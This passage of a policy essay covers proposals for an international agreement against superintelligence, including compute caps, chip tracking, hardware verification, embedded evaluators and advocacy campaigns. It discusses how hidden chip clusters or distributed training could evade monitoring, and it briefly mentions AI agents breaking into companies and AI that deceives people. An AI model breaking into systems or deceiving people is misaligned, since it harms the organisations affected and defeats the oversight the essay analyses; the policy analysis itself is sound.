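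North Korea is the clearest failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, but North Korea refused when the agency demanded access to two more sites. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for some years, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. Enforcement failed more than detection did, since inspectors had found the discrepancy fourteen years before the test.

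### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Many of the proposals that Hatz reviewed treat AI chips as the counterpart of plutonium and enriched uranium. Like those materials, the chips are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Very large data centres are also easy to notice, because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity.

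A model's weights are much harder to control than plutonium because people can copy them and keep them in many places at once. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run many of them on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them. Inspectors can therefore do far more before a model exists than after its release.

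Physics also fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium's enrichment to see how close it is to weapons grade, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, so a state that signs an AI treaty must police its own businesses as well as restrain itself. Cheating is somewhat harder to hide as a result, because company staff change jobs and talk to journalists. The state also faces a powerful industry with reasons to oppose the treaty.

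### The draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could kill everyone. They published their draft in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems, while letting people keep using existing models. Article IV sorts training runs by compute:

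| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

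Under Article V, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023, would have 120 days to move the chips to a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and could use them remotely. States would update a register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

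The draft's assumptions about chip speed explain why the limit is so low. The times below are based on those assumptions, and the last column gives the draft's estimates of how easily authorities could find a hidden site.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Poor |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
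| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the rule within two weeks but would need about three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. Inspectors would have the time between breaking the rule and building something dangerous to find the site. Such sites are a realistic worry, since Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors broke it up. At the draft's price, that is roughly 5,000 H100s, more than 300 times the draft's limit.

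Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could trade chips with one another, but states outside the agreement would normally get none. Access to chips is the main reward for joining, as with peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article VII, inspectors could check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether they gave the declared result. If inspectors still could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

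Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on faster or more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. As a precedent, they cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

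The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. This is realistic about who holds power but badly weakens the inspections. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council approved the visit, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases these inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum.

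### Responding to a breach

A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Article XII permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Most of these steps have recent precedents in Iran. UN sanctions preceded the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked many of its centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

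Sanctions may work better for AI than they did against North Korea. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a state that cannot make its own would soon fall behind without imports. North Korea, by contrast, had its own uranium and reactor.

Sanctions and strikes are of little use against the United States or China. Each could veto the council's response, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could cause a far worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. The only practical penalty for either country is that the other would resume racing, which deters cheating only if inspectors find the breach before it gives the cheater a decisive lead.

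Article XII is also dangerous because governments can be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A hidden AI project would be even harder to confirm from outside than a chemical weapons plant, so a treaty that authorises strikes should require an inspection first.

The AI draft tries to prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's from the nuclear treaty, which allowed a state to leave on three months' notice and keep its facilities. The draft requires a year's notice and the surrender or destruction of all large chip clusters. But a government determined to leave may refuse to hand them over.

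### Arguments for and against the draft

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would be intolerable in any other industry. They want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Delay would also spread more chips around the world and give governments time to build secret sites. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

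The most serious technical objection is that compute needs keep falling. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control over what people can build in unmonitored places, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, and they would soon be searching homes and offices. The research restrictions are meant to prevent these efficiency gains, but some have already happened. Magic's efficient run, which matched the base version of a leading Chinese model, used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the point at which the draft's ban begins. Inspectors could have rejected the run for using unapproved techniques, but only if the developer had declared it.

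The draft concentrates on training and leaves the use of existing models fairly free, because in 2025 Scher and colleagues doubted that those models could do much to speed up AI research. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research tasks. If such models can find better training methods, an agreement written today would also have to restrict what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive and harder to check.

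The limits would also heavily burden ordinary researchers. A run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $5,600, which a university group could afford. Any larger run would require two rival governments to send inspectors and sign a form. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal, but the ban would also cover teaching and publishing forbidden methods. A student researching how to train models with less electricity could be breaking international law.

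Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks, and their case for accepting them depends on a high estimate of the danger. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the research ban and still want to know where the large clusters are. The chip register and factory monitoring would help enforce almost any limit, including a much looser one, and would become harder to set up as chip production spread. They should therefore come first, and the draft's own staged plan also begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

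### What hardware checks can do today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of chips and rates how ready each was in April 2026. Some methods have more than one rating because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, visits to data centres, export controls |
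| Needs engineering but no new science | Chip registers, software that checks a chip's location, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant compute meters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only when several governments approve |

Even the usable methods have limits. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. If a country's data centres ran 10,000 large jobs, 100 of them training runs, software with that accuracy on both kinds would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The tests also involved customers who were not trying to hide anything. Power readings have a similar weakness, since climate simulations also use a lot of electricity, and Ansari found no published study of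 how often such readings mislead.

Location checks look more promising. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was no longer there, though not what the chip was doing.

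A treaty would gain most from the methods that still need research. One is proof of training, in which a developer regularly saves copies of a model during training and keeps a record of the data used. An inspector repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the results. If 2% of the record were false, 100 random checks would have about an 87% chance of including at least one false stretch. The inspector would not have to repeat the whole run, but would need a computer that both sides trusted. The method also would not detect training on undeclared chips.

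Reliable meters on the chips themselves are further off. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for finding faults, and an owner could falsify them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one. An agreement that depended on such meters could not work fully until the early 2030s, and by then China or others may be able to make advanced chips outside the current supply chain.

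A government with a specialised laboratory and unlimited time can defeat any chip's protections. Ansari argues that this is acceptable so long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as it does with the IAEA's seals. Attacking thousands of chips one at a time would also be very expensive. A weakness that somebody built into every chip at the factory would be more dangerous, which is one more reason to inspect the factories.

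Training spread across many small sites could undermine all of these methods. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the technique can reach that scale. If it can, monitoring large, visible data centres will no longer be a reliable way to detect frontier training.

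### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies are embedding independent evaluators, as Amodei proposed in September. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive access like an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

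Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside the company, unlike outsiders who test a finished model, can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees.

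*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, is also expanding its work with outside evaluators.

METR's first reports show how Anthropic's terms work in practice. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, including its disagreement over the early warning threshold. It also published a table showing which important evidence the redactions let it discuss and which they did not. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore learn METR's conclusions and roughly how much they are missing, but must take its reasoning largely on trust.

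The funding of evaluators is another weakness. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Huo reports doubts about both the science and the independence of such evaluations. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

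### What treaty inspectors would need

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with its permission, whereas treaty inspectors would need a right of entry. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and the Manchester Compact would call for something similar. A pledge leaves open who chooses the evaluators and what happens if a company makes them leave. Under the nuclear regime, a state can object to an individual inspector, but it cannot refuse inspection without breaking its agreement.

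Their task would also have to be narrower than METR's, which was to judge how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research from evidence that often had several plausible interpretations. Such judgments are valuable research but a poor basis for sanctions. Inspectors need questions that two competent teams would answer the same way, such as whether a developer used a model above the agreed score before the waiting period ended. Anthropic admits that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

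Companies could still protect their secrets, but they would not decide alone what the treaty body sees. Inspectors could give the body a full report and publish a short one with the finding and the reasons for it, and an independent panel could settle disputes over redactions. However, the treaty body would include the governments of rival developers, so companies would fear leaks. Companies will find inspections easier to accept if inspectors take less information off site.

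The evaluators' nationality may be the hardest problem. China is unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, and the US government would not want Chinese inspectors near Anthropic's unreleased models. A study by Ding, which Hatz discusses, found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. As a compromise, both countries could agree on the tests in advance and let evaluators from each developer's own country run them. Foreign inspectors would then repeat a random sample of the tests on computers that both sides had checked. The same rules would have to apply to Chinese developers. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for the work, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was assessing.

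Even with these changes, evaluators inside Anthropic could not find an undeclared laboratory. A chip register could help find one, though it would provide little information about how dangerous a model was. An agreement would need both the evaluators and the register, as well as a rule for what happens after a bad result. At present METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic still decides whether to carry on. A treaty could require the developer to stop training as soon as inspectors reported a serious breach, and to get its national regulator's permission before starting again.

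## What advocacy groups can and cannot do

An advocacy group tries to change what governments or companies do without having any formal power over them. It cannot sign a treaty, enter a data centre or fine a developer. But there are five jobs it can do that matter for an agreement on AI:

1. put a matter on the agenda, so that officials have to take a position
2. propose a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave
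3. supply expertise and draft texts to politicians who have few specialists
4. make opinions public that people have so far held privately
5. watch whether companies and governments keep their promises

A small group can do any of these things, but officials can ignore them. Political scientists have tried to explain why officials sometimes pay attention.

### How norms spread and how campaigners reach governments

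Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages in the life of a norm. In the first, people convinced that something must change, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Henri Dunant, for instance, saw wounded soldiers left to die at Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, the norm cascades as governments adopt it under international pressure, even if few of their citizens asked for it. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

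The cascade begins at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at roughly a third of all states. That would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members today. The supporters must also include critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For a limit on frontier AI, these are the United States and China.

Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) deals with campaigners whose own government will not listen. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises their "boomerang" theory: local activists ask international organisations for help, and those organisations persuade foreign governments or institutions to press the government that is blocking change. In the 1970s, Argentine families whose relatives had disappeared under military rule made no progress at home. They worked with groups such as Amnesty International, the United States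 cut military aid, and in 1979 the junta let in human rights investigators.

Campaigners blocked at home can ask foreign allies to press their government, but this "boomerang" strategy requires an ally with something to withhold. The United States had leverage over Argentina's generals because they wanted American aid and loans. No government has that kind of leverage over the United States, but the Netherlands and Japan supply equipment that chip makers need, and the European Union can set conditions for selling in its market. American campaigners might therefore find useful allies there. However, the American government can retaliate, and those allies depend on it for their defence.

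*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that start when international groups face an obstacle abroad and recruit local partners. Much AI advocacy looks like this. This approach is efficient, but a government can more easily dismiss a campaign that outsiders designed.

### The landmine ban of 1997

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Anti-personnel mines kill farmers and children long after a war ends, and the campaign argued that no military use could justify these deaths. Formal disarmament talks required consensus and produced only weak restrictions in 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to negotiate separately and return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a full ban. 122 governments signed it there in December 1997.

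The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty. The political scientist Petrova argues that the norm spread partly because great powers opposed it, since campaigners and the states leading the effort deliberately engineered its rapid adoption. The other negotiators refused American requests for exceptions, including one for Korea, and a text that every great power could accept would have banned much less.

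Behaviour changed, even among some states that never signed the treaty. The United States, for example, has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal exports have almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013. The campaign also did the fifth job well. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, so the campaign's researchers publish the annual *Landmine Monitor*, which compares each state's conduct with its promises.

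The norm has since weakened. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and casualties were back to about 16 a day in 2023. In 2024 the United States approved sending mines to Ukraine. States had found mines easy to give up while they felt safe, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which fear a Russian attack, decided to leave the treaty.

### The nuclear ban of 2017

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons copied the landmine campaign's strategy by stressing what the weapons do to people, working with sympathetic governments and going ahead without the great powers. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. More than 90 states have signed the treaty and more than 70 are full members, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no NATO member has joined.

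Some conduct changed marginally. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons, citing social and international changes. There is no similar effect on nuclear arsenals. China's grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 by 2025, and the other nuclear states are modernising theirs.

The campaigns to ban landmines and nuclear weapons won almost the same number of votes, and more than a third of all states have signed the nuclear ban, so the difference between them is which states joined. Britain and France had made landmines, and their support in 1997 brought in states whose conduct mattered. Each state with landmines that joined also reduced the danger directly by destroying its mines, whereas most members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up.

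A treaty against superintelligence would resemble the nuclear ban in this respect. Its first 64 members could easily hold less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power together. They could make frontier development look disreputable, and perhaps harder to finance, but they could not stop it. AI campaigners do have one advantage, because nobody yet has a superintelligent system to give up, whereas nuclear-armed states already had their weapons when the ban was adopted in 2017.

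### Five AI campaigns

Since 2023, campaigners have asked for everything from a full prohibition to research on how a slowdown might work.

| Campaign | Demand | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for | Three research organisations; more than 200 prominent signatories at launch, including Nobel laureates |
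| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Future of Life Institute; signatories from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser |
| PauseAI (since 2023) | A global pause on training the most powerful models | Volunteers in many countries |
| ControlAI (since 2023) | National and international prohibition of superintelligence | Lawmakers from several parties, mainly in Britain and Canada |
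| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | American support for tools to slow automated AI research | 1,171 employees of frontier developers |

The Global Call is the easiest to judge because it set a deadline. With less than a month left, governments have not made the agreement it called for. The phrase "red lines" has spread more widely than the Call's demand. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) reports that red lines came up at a civil-society session held straight after the UN's Global Dialogue in July. Maria Ressa, who announced the Call at the UN, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, now co-chair the UN's scientific panel, but this reflects their standing more than any effect of the Call.

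No government has adopted the Statement on Superintelligence, but it showed that a prohibition could attract support from both left and right. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) relied on a similar alliance, with trade unions, Christian groups and progressive Democrats alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI.

PauseAI is best known for protests, but it got its clearest result by checking whether Google had kept a promise. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google pledged to be open about how it tested its models for danger. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took weeks to publish a safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI accusing the company of breaking its word. The letter increased the pressure on Google to publish promptly, but Google said it had kept its commitments and did not clearly change its practice.

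ControlAI focuses on briefing lawmakers, most of whom had never heard of superintelligence before. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and has over 125 supporters in the British Parliament, fewer than one member in ten. Ishual (2026), who did most of the work in Canada, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and over 40 lawmakers now publicly support ControlAI's statement. If he briefed all of those supporters, about three in ten of the lawmakers he met signed. That is a high rate for a lobbyist, though politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than the rest.

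ControlAI also writes legislation. It drafted the superintelligence bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that such bills very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

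Ten weeks later Burnham proposed an agreement through the G20, though it contained no prohibition. The letter may have helped, but when he explained the proposal to MPs he relied on the AI Security Institute's warning. ControlAI can reasonably claim to have prepared Parliament for that warning, but not to have caused the proposal.

### Why a joint statement can matter to people who already agree

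The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Its signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

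Most signatories presumably held this view already. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, and common knowledge can change behaviour when private agreement cannot.

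Suppose two developers in an assurance game would each slow down if confident that the other would. A go-between privately tells the first that the second is willing, but the first does not know whether anyone has told the second that the first is willing too. If the first thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has, and the second will slow down only if told, then the first can be only 50% sure that the second will slow down. In the earlier example a developer needed to be more than two thirds sure, so the first keeps racing, although both are willing to slow down. If both had signed the same public statement, each would know that the other was willing, and would also know that the other knew of its own willingness.

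The same logic applies inside a company. An engineer who thinks she is alone in her doubts will probably keep quiet, and her silence makes her colleagues think they are alone too. Scher and colleagues put the leading companies' technical staff at about 5,000 in 2025. If that is still roughly right and most signatories are technical staff, the list covers more than a fifth of them. A manager can punish one dissenter far more easily than that many people, particularly when the chief executive has signed too.

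The statement made a fairly modest position common knowledge. Its signatories ask for the option of slowing down but leave open whether anyone should use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). Even a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sign such a statement and keep racing.

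The signatories' later actions are stronger evidence. Within five months Amodei had proposed a plan for pacing and delayed a training run. By then Pachocki and Kaplan had also published their companies' loss figures and begun arguing about how to measure a limit. Schulman had asked developers to start designing such mechanisms before the government did. But OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in only a week before the statement came out, so the same alarm may have led to both the signatures and the later restraint.

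### From an open letter to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. No leading developer paused. Three years later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cited the letter in support and quoted Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to slow down or pause if others did.

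On 3 September 2026 Sanders went further and, with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to ask for such a ban. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), based its case mostly on that summer's break-ins by AI agents. It also quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

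The record therefore shows that the letter influenced the earlier bill, and it is reasonable to guess that it also influenced the ban. Campaigners had made the idea of a prohibition familiar, but Sanders based most of his argument on the incidents and the companies' own statements. Current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

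The bill is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set out these main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules
- up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
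- a policy of seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere

The bill's weak point is its definition of the systems it bans. The ban covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might count as artificial general intelligence. A court could plausibly find that the ban covers Astra.

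The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these characteristics. The objection is sound, and a narrower ban could set a measurable limit and specify who tests for it, though the available measures are far from perfect.

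The bill has not become law and has little chance in a Congress that Republicans control. A rival bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on deploying agents, according to Common Dreams. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised Sanders and Casar for acting, but even it asked for "a more measured approach". Reason reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

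### The campaigns against restrictions

Opponents of restrictions have more money than supporters. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one light national framework in place of many state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports restrictions. Brockman has since endorsed OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence, so a donor's stated views do not reliably indicate what he will fund.

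The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen believes that slowing AI "will cost lives", California Insider reports. That concern is a strong argument against a general pause, but a much weaker one against a ban on superintelligence alone. Trump objects to outside control in principle, and told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Other critics want AI regulated but think campaigners have picked the wrong danger. In a 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that legislators can pass only so many laws and people can attend to only so many problems, so time spent on extinction would be taken from work on surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. They also thought extinction very unlikely, because AI depends on people for its power and chips, and people would have many chances to intervene before machines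 ran the whole supply chain.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less worried about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophic risks throughout. This does not fully refute the critics, because legislators' time may be more limited than the public's concern. But AI agents that break into companies are both a present harm and a sign of later ones, and a rule on monitoring them addresses both.

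Other critics suspect that these campaigns are a sales pitch for the big AI companies. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that a call to slow the frontier "functions like a moat" around those companies, and that existential risk is Anthropic's marketing. One way to test this suspicion is to ask whether a campaign's demands would hurt the companies. The employees' statement would not hurt their companies for now, and both of the leading ones endorsed it. ControlAI's prohibition would hit those companies first. The suspicion is therefore most plausible for the employees' statement, the mildest of the campaigns, and barely plausible for ControlAI's, the strictest.

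Campaigners also cite the companies' warnings to support their own demands. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union for a temporary pause, argues that politicians should listen if the people who know the technology best are asking for a break. A company that issues warnings to win favourable rules cannot easily stop others from using those warnings to demand stricter rules.

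### Separating signatures from results

Signatures and polls are the weakest evidence of influence because they require so little of the people who take part. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. They gave up nothing by saying so, and did not have to rank AI against wages or health care as a voting issue. Introducing a bill requires somewhat more of a politician, but most bills never become law.

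Advocates can point to a few enacted laws, but these are narrower than the campaigns' main demands. In 2024 Encode AI co-sponsored a California bill that would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Large AI companies and investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which Newsom signed. It dropped the shutdown requirement but made developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The veto may have helped, since it led Newsom to commission the expert report that shaped SB 53.

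The side with more money does not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the ban. Child-safety groups, musicians and Republican governors had opposed it, most of them for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

The tightest restrictions on AI construction in the United States also come from people with concerns other than superintelligence. By March 2026 more than 100 communities had imposed moratoriums on data centres, according to Sanders' office, and much of the opposition was about electricity bills, water and noise. These moratoriums are binding, and no campaign against superintelligence has yet won a binding restriction. However, they do little to slow frontier AI development, because a developer turned away by one county can usually build in another.

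In a book from the Colombian research centre Dejusticia (2018), Sikkink describes an "information paradox" in which advocates get better at exposing abuses, people therefore see more abuses, and advocacy appears less effective. If AI campaigners win a law requiring developers to report incidents, the number of known incidents will probably rise. Campaigners would do better to judge the law by how quickly developers report incidents and how often victims find out first.
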